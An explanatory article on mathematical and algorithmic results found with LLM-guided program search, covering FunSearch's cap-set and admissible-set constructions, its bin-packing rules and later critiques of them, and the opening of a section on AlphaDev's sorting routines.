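The same lift produced a new record in nine dimensions. The largest known cap set in seven dimensions splits into three layers of 112, 12 and 112 vectors, according to the value of one entry. The lift turns these into layers of 512, 80 and 512, for a total of 1,104 vectors, 22 more than the previous record, which FunSearch had only matched. Each outer layer is FunSearch's set in different coordinates. Applying the lift once more gives 5,056 vectors in eleven dimensions, fewer than the 5,504 already known. Holden had help from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with exploration, code and the manuscript, but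 the proof is short enough to follow by hand.

It isn't clear how much Holden's work drew on FunSearch's program. Holden builds on older cap sets and established ways of combining them, and cites the FunSearch team's explicit recipe and their comparison with the Hill cap, but doesn't say whether either suggested the lift.

Mathematicians are more interested in how quickly cap sets grow with the dimension than in the record for any one dimension, as Davis (2024) notes in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*. Lu (2026) uses the 512 vectors to improve a bound on that growth in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*. Lu deletes the first entry of each vector and keeps the 160 shorter vectors that each come from two different originals. These form the core of one of the building blocks for cap sets in very high dimensions.

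In the restatement, the conditions depend on whether the first entry is zero, but not on whether it is 1 or 2. Changing a 1 there to a 2 in any vector of the set therefore gives another vector in the set. The set contains 320 vectors with a nonzero first entry, which form Lu's 160 pairs.

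## The symmetry found in FunSearch's admissible-set program

The team noticed a symmetry in the code of one admissible-set program that FunSearch had found. They rewrote the skeleton so that the search considered only sets with that symmetry, and it found much larger sets than before. Larger admissible sets give better lower bounds on how fast cap sets grow with the dimension.

### Capacity

If c(n) is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the capacity is the number that the nth root of c(n) approaches as n increases. The capacity is at least 2, because the vectors made only of 0s and 1s form a cap set of size 2ⁿ, and at most 3, because there are only 3ⁿ vectors.

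Every cap set gives a lower bound on the capacity. Writing two of the Hill cap's 112 six-dimensional vectors side by side, in every possible combination, gives 112² vectors in 12 dimensions. Three of these sum to zero only if their left halves and their right halves each sum to zero, which in a cap set happens only when the three halves are identical. The longer vectors therefore also form a cap set. Repeating the step shows that the capacity is at least the sixth root of 112, about 2.1955. The same calculation for FunSearch's 512-vector set gives only 2.181, so a record in one dimension doesn't necessarily improve the bound on the capacity. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026) prove in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* that a bound obtained this way is always below the capacity, whichever cap set it starts from.

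The best upper bound on the capacity is 2.756, which Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2016. According to *A superlinear improvement on line-free sets in $\mathbb{F}_p^3$* (2026), the best improvement since then is by a factor of √n, which is too small to change this bound.

### How admissible sets combine small cap sets

Mathematicians get better lower bounds by combining several small sets instead of repeating one. A small example shows how. In two dimensions, let P contain only 00, let Q contain 10, 20, 01 and 02, and let R contain 11, 22, 12 and 21. All three are cap sets. Now treat each of these five vectors as a recipe, in which 0 stands for P, 1 for Q and 2 for R:

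02222, 10222, 11022, 11102, 11110

In the recipe 10222, a vector from Q is followed by 00 and then three vectors from R, which gives 4 × 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 vectors. The five recipes together give 1,280 vectors in ten dimensions, whereas joining five vectors from Q in every combination gives only 1,024.

The 1,280 vectors contain no forbidden triple. Suppose three of them sum to zero. If they all follow the same recipe, each block of two entries comes from a single small cap set, so the three vectors are identical. If two follow one recipe and the third another, two of the vectors have 00 in the block where the first recipe has its 0, and the third doesn't, so that block can't sum to zero. If all three recipes differ, one has its 0 between the 0s of the other two. In that position the other recipes have a 1 and a 2, so the block adds 00, a vector from Q and a vector from R. The sum is zero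 only if the last two are negatives of each other, but the negative of a vector in Q is also in Q, not R.

An admissible set is a collection of recipes for which this argument works. Romera-Paredes and colleagues use the version in which all the vectors have the same length n and the same number w of nonzero entries. It has two conditions:

- No two vectors have their nonzero entries in exactly the same positions.
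- For any three vectors, there is a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two 0s and a nonzero entry.

The set can't have more vectors than there are ways to choose w positions out of n. A set that reaches this limit is full, and mathematicians write it as I(n,w). The five recipes above form an I(5,4).

*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that the record bounds start from better small sets and apply the construction repeatedly. Yves Edel used this method in 2004 to show that the capacity is at least 2.2173. The record ten years earlier was 2.2101, according to *The cap set constant*, an online table of bounds. Edel's bound stood for almost two decades, until Fred Tyrrell found an I(11,7), with 330 vectors, and raised the bound to 2.2180.

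Tyrrell conjectured that full admissible sets exist for every n and w. Pebody (2024) disproved this in *Admissable sets do not exist for all parameters*, by showing that no full set I(n,4) exists once n is large enough. A search for larger sets may therefore find only sets that aren't full.

### The program for I(12,7)

FunSearch looked for an I(12,7) admissible set, which has 792 vectors. The program skeleton was much like the one for cap sets, but its candidates were the 101,376 vectors of length 12 with seven nonzero entries. The search found a priority function that built the full set. This raised the lower bound on the capacity to 2.2184 before anyone had read the code.

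With shorter names and nested conditions, the function is:

```python
def priority(v):
    score = 0.0
    for i in range(12):
        group = i % 4
        here, back = v[i], v[i - 4]
        if here == 1:
            score -= 0.9 ** group
            if back == 1:
                score -= 0.98 ** (30 - group)
        if here == 2:
            score -= 0.98 ** (30 - group)
            if back != 0:
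                score -= 0.98 ** (30 - group)
    return score
```

Each nonzero entry lowers the priority by an amount that depends on the entry, its position and the entry four places earlier. The numbers 0.9, 0.98 and 30 have no obvious meaning, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed two regularities in how the function uses positions.

One regularity is that the position `i` affects the penalties only through its remainder when divided by 4. The function therefore treats the positions within each of these four groups alike: 0, 4 and 8; 1, 5 and 9; 2, 6 and 10; and 3, 7 and 11. The other regularity is that the function compares only entries four places apart, which always belong to the same group. This holds even at the start of the vector, because Python counts negative positions from the end. At position 0, the function reads `v[-4]`, which is position 8. Each group therefore works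 like a ring of three positions.

Rotating the entries of a group therefore doesn't change the priority. Suppose positions 0, 4 and 8 contain 1, 2 and 0. Rotating them gives 0, 1, 2 and then 2, 0, 1. In all three orders the 2 comes one step after the 1 around the ring, and the group lowers the priority by about 2.09. Other reorderings can change the priority. If the group contains 2, 1, 0 instead, the 1 comes one step after the 2, and the group lowers the priority by only about 1.55. Since the four groups rotate independently, a vector can have up to 3⁴ = 81 versions with the same priority.

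### Why the set needed a separate check

A symmetric priority function doesn't guarantee a symmetric set. When a vector and its rotations have equal priorities, the skeleton takes the one that comes first in numerical order, and this may rule out the others. For instance, if a group contains 1, 1 and 2, rotating it moves the 2 but leaves the nonzero entries in the same positions. An admissible set can contain only one of the three rotations, so the skeleton would keep the first and skip the other two.

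The team therefore checked the 792 vectors directly and found that rotating the coordinates within any of the four groups left the set unchanged. They used the term "symmetric" for admissible sets with this property. The smallest interesting example is an I(3,2) made up of three vectors, 012, 201 and 120, which are the rotations of a single vector.

### A search for a more readable program

While they were reading the function, the team also used FunSearch to evolve it into a version that might be easier to understand. This required a numerical measure of readability. They counted the vectors that the skeleton had left out of the set even though their priority was higher than that of at least one vector in it. The new score was

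size of the set − 0.000001 × number of such vectors

If the count were zero, the set would be the 792 vectors with the highest priorities, and the priority function alone would describe it. The higher the count, the more the set depends on which vectors the skeleton skips. The penalty is tiny because the search still had to produce a full set. There are only 531,441 vectors of length 12, so the penalty is always less than the score for one vector, and giving up part of the set for a more readable program could never raise the total score.

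The resulting function builds a full I(12,7) too, but it is longer. It keeps everything in the first function and adds five conditions, each of which looks at all three entries of a group. Their combined effect is to lower the priority further when a group contains one of four patterns, in any rotation:

| Pattern around the ring | Extra penalty |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 2.2 |
| 0, 2, 2 | 6.3 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 6.3 |
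| 1, 2, 2 | about 7.4 |

These are exactly the patterns that a symmetric admissible set can't contain. If such a set contains a vector, it must also contain the vectors made by rotating any one of its groups. For 0, 1, 1, the rotations are 011, 101 and 110, which have two 1s and a 0 in every position, so they break the rule about three vectors. The pattern 0, 2, 2 fails in the same way. For 1, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 2, the rotations all have their nonzero entries in the same positions, which is also forbidden. Only 11,520 of the 101,376 candidates avoid all four patterns, so the added conditions push most of the unusable vectors further down the order.

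Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that the longer version made the regularities easier to see, since it repeatedly refers to entries four and eight places apart. But they had already begun to notice interesting features in the first version, which contains both regularities. It isn't clear whether they would have missed the symmetry without the second search. They didn't report how much the count of left-out vectors fell, or test whether a lower count makes programs easier to read in general.

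### Searching only symmetric sets

The team guessed that large symmetric sets might also exist for longer vectors, so they wrote a new skeleton that could build only symmetric sets. It reorders the positions so that the three in each group are adjacent. Up to rotation, there are 11 ways to fill a group. Four of these are impossible, which leaves seven: 000, 001, 002, 012, 021, 111 and 222. The skeleton represents each group by one symbol for its pattern, so a vector of length 15 becomes a word of five symbols, which stands for that vector and all its rotations.

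This shrinks the search space from 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 vectors of length 15 to 7⁵ = 16,807 words. For an I(15,10), only candidates with ten nonzero entries matter, and their number falls from 3,075,072 to 2,432.

The skeleton also has to check which words can be combined. The team tested each combination of three symbols to see whether their rotations always include a position that satisfies the rule about three vectors. This holds for 49 of the 84 possible combinations. The team then proved that any collection of words that passes the corresponding checks expands into a valid admissible set. The new skeleton therefore can't return an invalid set, though it can miss sets that aren't symmetric.

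In dimensions 3, 6, 9 and 12, FunSearch found symmetric sets for every possible number of nonzero entries. The team then moved on to larger dimensions, where each new set improved the bound:

| Set | Vectors | Largest possible number | Lower bound on the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(11,7), from Tyrrell | 330 | 330 | 2.2180 |
| I(12,7), before the symmetry was known | 792 | 792 | 2.2184 |
| I(15,10), symmetric | 3,003 | 3,003 | 2.2194 |
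| Length 21, 15 nonzero entries, symmetric | 43,596 | 54,264 | 2.2200 |
| Length 24, 17 nonzero entries, symmetric | 237,984 | 346,104 | 2.2202 |

About four fifths of the improvement over Tyrrell's bound came after the team read the program. Small differences in the base compound with each added dimension, so raising it from 2.2180 to 2.2202 multiplies the growth over 1,000 dimensions by about 2.7.

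The restriction was probably essential for the last two sets. The original skeleton lists every vector of the given length, and there are more than 282 billion vectors of length 24. The programs had 120 seconds and 5 gigabytes of memory, far too little to list them all. The new skeleton lists 5.8 million words instead.

Novikov told Dharna and colleagues that noticing the symmetry gave the team a new insight into the problem. Novikov also quoted Ellenberg, who co-authored the FunSearch work with Google DeepMind, as saying of its solutions, "When I study them, I learn something." Ellenberg's opinion isn't independent, but the symmetry is a specific example of such a lesson, and it helped the team find larger sets.

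The team didn't repeat the process with the programs that produced those larger sets. They published the functions without restating them or identifying a further symmetry. The function behind the 2.2202 bound combines square roots, powers of 0.95 and 0.02, and comparisons with entries one, two and eight places back. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but it gives little idea of why the set is so large.

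### How rare symmetric sets are

FunSearch found a full I(12,7) set in three of five runs with the original skeleton. All three sets were symmetric, although nothing in that skeleton favours symmetry. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of all full I(12,7) sets are symmetric.

A short argument supports that figure. Swapping all the 1s and 2s in one position turns an admissible set into another, because the rules treat 1 and 2 alike. There are 12 positions, so these swaps put every full set in a family of 2¹² = 4,096 sets. To turn one symmetric set into another, the swaps must treat the three positions in each group alike, which leaves only 2⁴ = 16 choices. For any given grouping of the positions, at most 16 of the 4,096 sets in each family are symmetric, or one in 256.

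Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain the preference by noting that a symmetric set takes less information to specify and that LLMs tend to write code like people's. The program fits this explanation, since a single loop applies the same few rules at every position. Python's treatment of negative positions also helped, because without it the comparisons at the start of the vector would have needed separate code, and the groups might not have formed complete rings.

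### Comparison with a SAT solver

Tyrrell had found the admissible set I(11,7) with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of logical conditions. To compare this approach with FunSearch, the team gave each problem to CP-SAT, a leading free solver. They chose ten variables at random and ran 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel, one for each combination of those variables' values. Each copy ran for at least 50 hours.

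| Method | I(9,5) | I(10,6) | I(11,7) | I(12,7) | I(15,10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solver | found | – | – | – | – |
| FunSearch | found | found | found | found | – |
| SAT solver with Tyrrell's restrictions | found | found | found | – | – |
| FunSearch with the symmetry | found | found | found | found | found |

Without extra restrictions, FunSearch clearly went further. The lower half of the table is harder to interpret, because the two methods had different help. Tyrrell's restrictions came from studying smaller admissible sets and, in Tyrrell's words, "a healthy dose of educated guesswork". Romera-Paredes and colleagues didn't give the solver the symmetry that they gave FunSearch. With it, the solver would have had only 2,432 candidates instead of about three million, and might also have found the I(15,10). FunSearch failed on I(15,10) without the symmetry, so the symmetry did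 make a larger problem solvable, but the comparison doesn't rule out that other kinds of search could have benefited too.

Tyrrell's restrictions also show that people can learn useful patterns from lists of vectors. FunSearch's code made one pattern much easier to spot, because the groups of positions were written into it.

### Later bounds

FunSearch's bound is no longer the best. *Past and future of the cap set problem* (2024) gives a bound of 2.2208, found by Eric Naslund. According to Lu, the LLM-based program search X-evolve reached 2.2203 in 2025 using longer admissible vectors. This beat FunSearch's bound but not Naslund's. In September 2026, Naslund announced a bound of 2.22175.

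Lu's own bound, from November 2026, is the highest so far, at 2.229206. The increase over Naslund's announcement is more than three times FunSearch's total improvement. Lu's method starts from blocks of seven entries, including the one built around the 160 vectors from FunSearch's cap set. Earlier constructions required each small set to be a cap set, but Lu's blocks can contain forbidden triples, which leaves room for more vectors in each block. This is possible because the method fills many blocks at once and uses a cap set in a much larger space to choose which combinations to keep.

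Repeating the method improves the bound further, because a better bound on the capacity guarantees larger cap sets for filling the blocks. The first round raises the trivial bound of 2 to 2.22886, and further rounds raise it to 2.229206, after which it barely improves. Lu checked the final figure with exact whole-number arithmetic. It is still far below the upper limit of 2.756. The construction doesn't use the symmetry of FunSearch's admissible sets.

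## FunSearch's rules for packing items into bins

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the size of the next is known. Companies face this problem when they cut materials to length or assign jobs to computers. Google DeepMind later used program search to help assign jobs in Google's data centres.

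The two usual rules are first fit and best fit. First fit puts each item in the oldest bin that has room for it, while best fit puts it in the fullest bin that has room. Both open a new bin only when the item fits in none of the open ones. *ORL* (2019), which tests reinforcement learning on problems of this kind, cites a proof that best fit never uses more than 1.7 times the smallest possible number of bins.

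Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to look for a better rule, starting from best fit. The evolved function receives the size of the new item and the free space in each bin, and returns a score for every bin. The skeleton puts the item in the bin with the highest score, or the earliest such bin if several tie. Empty bins are always among the bins scored, so a rule can open a new bin even when an older one has room. Each rule is itself scored by its average performance on some test problems. That average doesn't establish how the rule will do on other problems, so understanding the rule matters more here than for a cap set.

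### A rule made of thresholds

OR-Library, a public collection of test problems, has four bin-packing datasets called OR1 to OR4. The bins hold 150 units, and the item sizes are random whole numbers from 20 to 100. Each problem has 120 items in OR1 and 1,000 in OR4. The team ran the search on 20 new random problems like those in OR1. The best rule it found looks only at how much space the item would leave in a bin:

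| Space left in the bin | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 30 arrives when one open bin has 38 units free and another has 60. It would leave a gap of 8 in the first or 30 in the second. The rule scores these gaps 0.9 and 0.99, so it picks the emptier bin, whereas best fit picks the fuller one.

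If the next two items have sizes 38 and 30, the rule puts each in a bin it fills exactly. Best fit has already used up the space for the 38, so it puts that item in the other bin, leaving a gap of 22, and has to open a third bin for the item of size 30. But the rule's advantage depends on which items come next. If the next item has size 60 instead, best fit still has a bin that the item fills exactly, while the rule has to open a new one.

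Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that several of the rules FunSearch found use the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise prefer a bin that will still have plenty of space. This avoids leaving gaps that are hard to fill. No item in these datasets is smaller than 20, so a gap of 8 to 19 stays empty. A gap of 21 is little better, because only 2 of the 81 possible item sizes fit into it, whereas 11 fit into a gap of 30.

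The table is still more complicated than it needs to be. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) point out in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* that the rule never leaves a gap of 8 to 21. An empty bin always scores 0.99, which beats every score in that range. The differences between the scores 0.9, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 therefore have no effect, and five of the ten conditions in the code can be removed. In the example above, if the bin with 60 units free didn't exist, the rule would open a new bin and leave the 38 units free for a better match.

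The supplement to the FunSearch paper also contains a shorter OR rule, which does slightly worse than the table but still clearly beats first fit and best fit. It computes

x = 1.56 × free − item − 4 × ln(free) + 0.16

for each bin, replaces x with 0.56 × item wherever x is larger than the item, and picks the bin with the lowest result. This looks nothing like a table of thresholds, but it behaves like one. An item of size 30 goes into the fullest bin if that leaves a gap of 9 or less. It never leaves a gap of 10 to 18, and otherwise goes into the first bin where it leaves at least 19. For larger items the smallest acceptable gap is larger, reaching 41 for an item of 100. The formula is shorter than the table, but a reader has to put numbers into it to discover that the two follow almost the same policy.

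### The gain over best fit

The team also evolved a rule for items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that resembles the spread of job sizes in many real scheduling problems. Each bin holds 100 units, and the average item is about 40. The results below show the extra bins used beyond a lower bound, as a percentage of that bound. The bound applies to a packer who sees all the items in advance, so an online rule generally can't reach it.

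| Dataset | FunSearch | Best fit | First fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 5.30% | 5.81% | 6.42% |
| OR2 | 4.19% | 6.06% | 6.45% |
| OR3 | 3.11% | 5.37% | 5.74% |
| OR4 | 2.47% | 4.94% | 5.23% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 0.68% | 3.98% | 4.23% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 0.32% | 3.90% | 4.20% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 0.03% | 3.79% | 4.00% |

On OR1, where a problem has 120 items and needs about 48 bins, the rule saves only one bin in every four problems. On OR4, where a problem needs about 400 bins, it saves about ten bins per problem.

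The Weibull percentages look even more impressive, and bin counts help explain why. The three streams need roughly 2,000, 4,000 and 40,000 bins, so FunSearch's excess is about 14, 13 and 12 bins, nearly the same even for a stream twenty times as long. Best fit's excess grows with the stream, from about 80 bins to more than 1,500. The FunSearch rule seems to waste a roughly fixed amount of space in the bins still open when the items run out, and almost none elsewhere.

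Romera-Paredes and colleagues repeated the Weibull search ten times, and every run beat both standard rules, with an average excess of 0.44% on 10,000 items. They trained on streams of 5,000 items and excluded any function that explicitly used the number of bins, so that the rules would work for streams of other lengths.

### The Weibull rule

The best Weibull rule is only three lines long. Here `free` is the list of free spaces:

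```python
score = (free - max(free))**2 / item + free**2 / item**2 + free**2 / item**3
score[free > item] *= -1
score[1:] -= score[:-1]
```

The first line gives nearly full bins high scores and nearly empty ones low scores. The second makes the score negative for every bin that would have space left over, leaving only exact fits positive. If the rule stopped there, it would be easy to describe but would perform very badly, because it would use a bin that the item fills exactly and otherwise almost always open a new one.

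The third line makes the rule work, and it is also the hardest to explain. It subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. A bin's chances therefore depend on how full its neighbour is, although the neighbour has no bearing on whether the item fits well. Suppose an item of size 20 arrives when two open bins have 30 and 60 units free:

| Order of the bins | Scores after the second line | Scores after the third line | Choice |
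|---|---|---|---|
| 30 free, 60 free, new bin | −247, −89, −26 | −247, 158, 63 | the bin with 60 free |
| 60 free, 30 free, new bin | −89, −247, −26 | −89, −158, 221 | the new bin |

The bins and the item are the same in both cases, but swapping the two open bins changes the decision.

Herrmann and Pallez, who work on scheduling, say they could get no further by reading the code, so they experimented. They ran the rule on 50,000 items and compared each decision with the one worst fit would make. Worst fit puts an item in the emptiest open bin if it fits. When both rules used an open bin, they usually chose the same one. The main difference was that the FunSearch rule often opened a new bin when worst fit would have left a gap of less than about 20.

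This led to a restatement of the rule in three steps. An item goes into a bin that it fills exactly, if there is one. Otherwise it goes into the emptiest open bin, provided that more than 20 units will be left. If neither is possible, it goes into a new bin. Like the OR rule, this avoids leaving small gaps, which are hard to fill because few items in this distribution are smaller than 20. The restatement is only approximate, though. In the second row of the table above, it would choose the bin with 60 units free, but the actual rule opens a new one.

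The number 20 doesn't appear in the code. Herrmann and Pallez argue that the rule isn't interpretable because they studied it exactly as they would have studied a black box, a system whose inner workings nobody can see. Their test is whether a person who reads the rule could have predicted that it would beat best fit. The Weibull rule clearly fails this test, while the OR rule, whose performance they call relatively easy to interpret, comes close to passing.

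*Ballad* (2026), a later system, uses the Weibull rule as a starting program and describes it as a "handcrafted polynomial" followed by a "neighbour-difference smoothing pass". But FunSearch wrote the polynomial, so it wasn't handcrafted, and subtracting neighbouring scores exaggerates differences instead of smoothing them. The description also doesn't explain why these operations should pack items well.

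Other searches have also produced rules that are hard to read, even though they are written as code. *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024) searched on the same five Weibull problems as FunSearch, and its best rule combines exponentials with a square root. Herrmann and Pallez found this rule less opaque than FunSearch's, because each bin's score depends only on that bin, but still hard to explain. The best rule for OR1 in *QUBE* (2024) raises a bin's position in the list to the 52nd power and a scaled item size to the 67th.

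### Simpler rules with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez worked out what the FunSearch rules did, then wrote simpler ones. They first reduced the OR table to two instructions: use best fit among the bins where the item would leave less than 7 units free, and if there are none, use first fit among those where it would leave more than 21. On 1,000 random problems with 500 items each, this version used the same number of bins as the original 68.8% of the time and never differed by more than one bin.

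They then replaced 7 and 21 with two adjustable thresholds, a and b. An item goes into the best-fitting bin if the gap is at most a. Otherwise it goes into a bin where the gap is at least b, or into a new bin if there is none. For the second step they tried first fit, best fit and worst fit. The best versions did better than FunSearch's rules on the distributions that FunSearch had trained on:

| Item sizes | Best two-threshold rule | Fewer bins than the FunSearch rule | Fewer bins than best fit |
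|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Library | a = 5, b = 24, then first fit | 0.71% | 2.71% |
| Weibull | a = 1, b = 21, then worst fit | 0.12% | 3.39% |

Several other pairs of thresholds did almost as well. All the experiments, including the search for thresholds, took a few minutes on a laptop, while a FunSearch experiment typically needs about a million programs generated by an LLM.

The two-threshold rules also outperformed FunSearch's on the other uniform and Weibull distributions that Herrmann and Pallez tried. That comparison is less fair, because they chose new thresholds for each distribution and left the FunSearch rules unchanged. They acknowledge that with fixed thresholds their rules would be just as specialised. However, a person can see how to adapt the simpler rules. If the smallest item has size 40 instead of 20, b should probably rise as well, but nobody can tell from the three-line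 Weibull rule which numbers to adjust.

The restatement also shows when the strategy should fail. It needs a distribution with few small items, since otherwise even small gaps are useful. If every item has size 1 and b is 21, a bin with capacity 100 stops accepting items when it is about 79% full, and the packing needs about 27% more bins than necessary. The strategy also needs a long stream, so that suitable items have time to arrive. Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit did better on average than the FunSearch rule on OR-type problems with fewer than 90 items. FunSearch's reported results don't show either weakness, because every dataset has few small items and at least 120 items in all.

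### Performance on other problems

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) ran the broadest test of these rules in *Beyond the Hype*. They collected 6,064 problems from 12 datasets and compared five rules from LLM-based searches with five designed by people. Three of the LLM-based rules came from FunSearch: the OR table, the Weibull rule and another short OR rule. Many of the datasets were made for offline packing and listed the items in a convenient order, so the team shuffled the items.

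Best fit came first overall, with an average excess of 5.85%, and had the lowest excess on all but two of the datasets. The OR table came second, though it never had the lowest excess outright on any dataset. The other OR rule had the lowest excess on one dataset but came eighth overall. The Weibull rule came last on every dataset. Its average excess was 113.21%, or more than twice as many bins as the lower bound, and it had the best result on only one of the 6,064 problems.

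The OR table's second place is probably weak evidence of how good its strategy is. The thresholds of 7 and 21 are in the units of the original problem, where a bin holds 150. In nine of the twelve datasets the bins hold at least 1,000 units, and in one they hold at least 500,000. Few items there will leave a gap as small as 21, so nearly every bin scores 0.99 and the skeleton takes the first one. The rule then becomes first fit, which is a decent general rule. This would also explain why it tied with first fit, among others, on a dataset where the bins hold 1,000.

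Sim and colleagues also tried adjusting the constants in the evolved rules with irace, a standard tuning program. Over the whole collection, this changed the excess only slightly, and for some rules it increased the excess. The tuned OR table did worse even on the type of problem it came from, where its excess on OR4 rose from 2.47% to 5.16%. They concluded that the rules were too specialised for tuning to help. Herrmann and Pallez had more success with tuning, perhaps because they first reduced ten thresholds to the two that mattered.

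Sim and colleagues also evolved 100 problems for each of nine rules, designed so that the chosen rule would win, using item sizes from 20 to 100. They then tested each rule on the 800 problems designed for the other eight. The OR table came within 1% of the winner on 20% of these problems and the second OR rule on 28%, compared with 12% for best fit. The Weibull rule came within 10% of the winner on only 6%. The two OR rules therefore work well on unusual orderings of the item sizes they were trained on, but less well on other sizes.

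### Worst-case inputs

An average score can also hide rare but serious failures. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, studied this for a different problem, routing traffic through a computer network. They had FunSearch improve a rule that Microsoft uses, then tested the results on 1,500 inputs chosen because the original rule handled them badly. FunSearch reduced the largest shortfall from the optimum to 14% of its original size, while their own system, Robusta, reduced it to 0.5%. Robusta gives the LLM examples of inputs on which a rule fails, along with suggestions based on an analysis of those failures, and writes separate rules for different kinds of input. The study didn't test any packing rules, so it supports a general concern about average scores but doesn't measure how badly the OR and Weibull rules can fail.

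In a follow-up closer to bin packing, *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to write rules for accepting or rejecting requests to a processor with limited capacity. When they scored the rules by average performance, the resulting rules did worse than accepting requests in order of arrival on 7.5% of streams, most of them short. The rules rejected low-value requests to keep capacity for better ones, which sometimes never came. The OR rule takes the same risk when it leaves a gap for a later item.

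They then changed the score to the average over the worst 5% of cases, measured against the existing rule. The new rules did worse than that rule on fewer than 0.01% of streams. With the same score, all five searches for ways to assign virtual machines to servers produced rules that beat a close relative of best fit, both on average and in the worst 5% of cases, with 99% statistical confidence. But in online packing where each item needs two resources, none of five searches met that standard.

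### Whether the lesson was new

Herrmann and Pallez dispute that FunSearch made a mathematical discovery about bin packing. They found no earlier research on online packing with these distributions, and think this is most likely because nobody considered the question important. If so, beating best fit there would show only that best fit is a weak baseline on an easy problem, which their two-threshold rules seem to confirm. They also looked for later work that built on the ideas in FunSearch's packing rules and found none, although by October 2025 the FunSearch paper had 744 citations, 91 of them in papers that mention bin packing.

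Older research gives further reasons for doubt. *ORL* describes methods, dating back to 2004, that estimate the distribution of item sizes from the stream and use it to guide each decision. A packer who knows that no item is smaller than 20 would avoid leaving a gap of 15, because nothing could fill it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues themselves mention earlier rules, evolved by computer, that beat best fit by using a record of earlier items.

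Other researchers used a "policy matrix", a table with a separate score for each combination of item size and free space. In *CHAMP*, Asta, Özcan and Parkes searched for good tables of this kind. In *Heuristic generation via parameter tuning for online bin packing*, Yarimcam, Asta and colleagues (2015) used irace to fill in such tables and beat the standard rules on various online problems. This research weakens Herrmann and Pallez's suggestion that nobody had taken an interest in such questions, and they don't discuss it.

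FunSearch's OR rule could be written as a policy matrix, since its scores depend only on the item's size and the bin's free space. For the OR-Library problems, that matrix would have 7,371 entries. Someone reading it might eventually notice that each entry depends only on the difference between the two sizes, and that differences from 8 to 21 never get the highest score. The first pattern is explicit in the program, and the second is easy to work out from it. Even if the strategy wasn't new, FunSearch expressed it in a form that people could understand and improve.

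Another possible reply to the criticism is that the FunSearch team made its boldest claims about cap sets. For bin packing, the team mainly claimed to beat widely used rules, which it did, though it also called the distributions "well-studied". Herrmann and Pallez concede that it may have helped them to know in advance that something better than best fit existed. They add that their study seems to support the process the FunSearch team had proposed, in which a search produces a solution and researchers look for useful features in it, but they insist that the insight came from their analysis. That seems right for the Weibull rule, but the main idea of the OR rule was already in the code, and the FunSearch team had described it in 2023.

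Bin packing has since provided a clearer case of people learning something new from a program found by search. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) used FunSearch to look for difficult lists of items rather than packing rules. It sought lists that the best-fit rule packs badly even when the items arrive in random order. The evaluator shuffled each list 10,000 times and compared the average number of bins best fit used with the optimum. The best program contained obvious repetitions, and the researchers simplified it to a list with two parameters. From this they derived a family of examples with bins of capacity m(m + 1), m items of size m + 1, and m + 1 items of size m, for any whole number m.

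With m = 3, the bins hold 12 units, and there are three items of size 4 and four of size 3. The items fit in two bins if each bin holds only one size. A bin with both sizes can't be exactly full, because the only ways to make 12 are 4 + 4 + 4 and 3 + 3 + 3 + 3. The items total 24 units, so a packing that mixes sizes needs a third bin. As m grows, best fit becomes almost certain to mix the two sizes when the items arrive in random order, so it can need 1.5 times the optimal number of bins. The worst random-order example known before had a ratio of 1.3.

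## AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five numbers

Google DeepMind published AlphaDev in June 2023, six months before FunSearch. Like Massalin's superoptimizer, it produces assembly code, and its best-known results are short routines for sorting a few numbers. Sorting libraries run such routines constantly, because they split long lists into smaller pieces and use the routines to sort the smallest ones. Programmers had already optimised these routines so thoroughly that removing a single instruction was a notable result. AlphaDev removed one from the routine for three numbers, and people who read the new routine could show in one line why the instruction wasn't needed.

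### Sorting as a one-player game

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, describe the search as a single-player game. AlphaDev starts with an empty program and appends one assembly instruction per move. After each move, the evaluator runs the program on a set of test inputs and compares the results with the correctly sorted numbers. The reward combines correctness with speed. For speed, the evaluator either subtracts a penalty for each instruction or uses the program's measured running time (latency). The game ends after a limited number of moves, and AlphaDev wins if its program is both correct and fast.

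Mankowitz and colleagues used the length penalty for the routines in this section. This is reasonable because none of the routines contains branches, and in a sample of correct branchless programs for sorting three to seven numbers, the team found correlations of at least 0.98 between length and latency.

A single wrong instruction can make the whole program useless, and there are far too many programs to try them all. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) counts about 10⁴⁰ possible programs of the same length as the shortest one that sorts four numbers. AlphaDev narrows the search with the method of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play chess, shogi and Go. A neural network receives the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on the test inputs. It outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible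 next instruction, and a value, which predicts how much reward the program will eventually earn.

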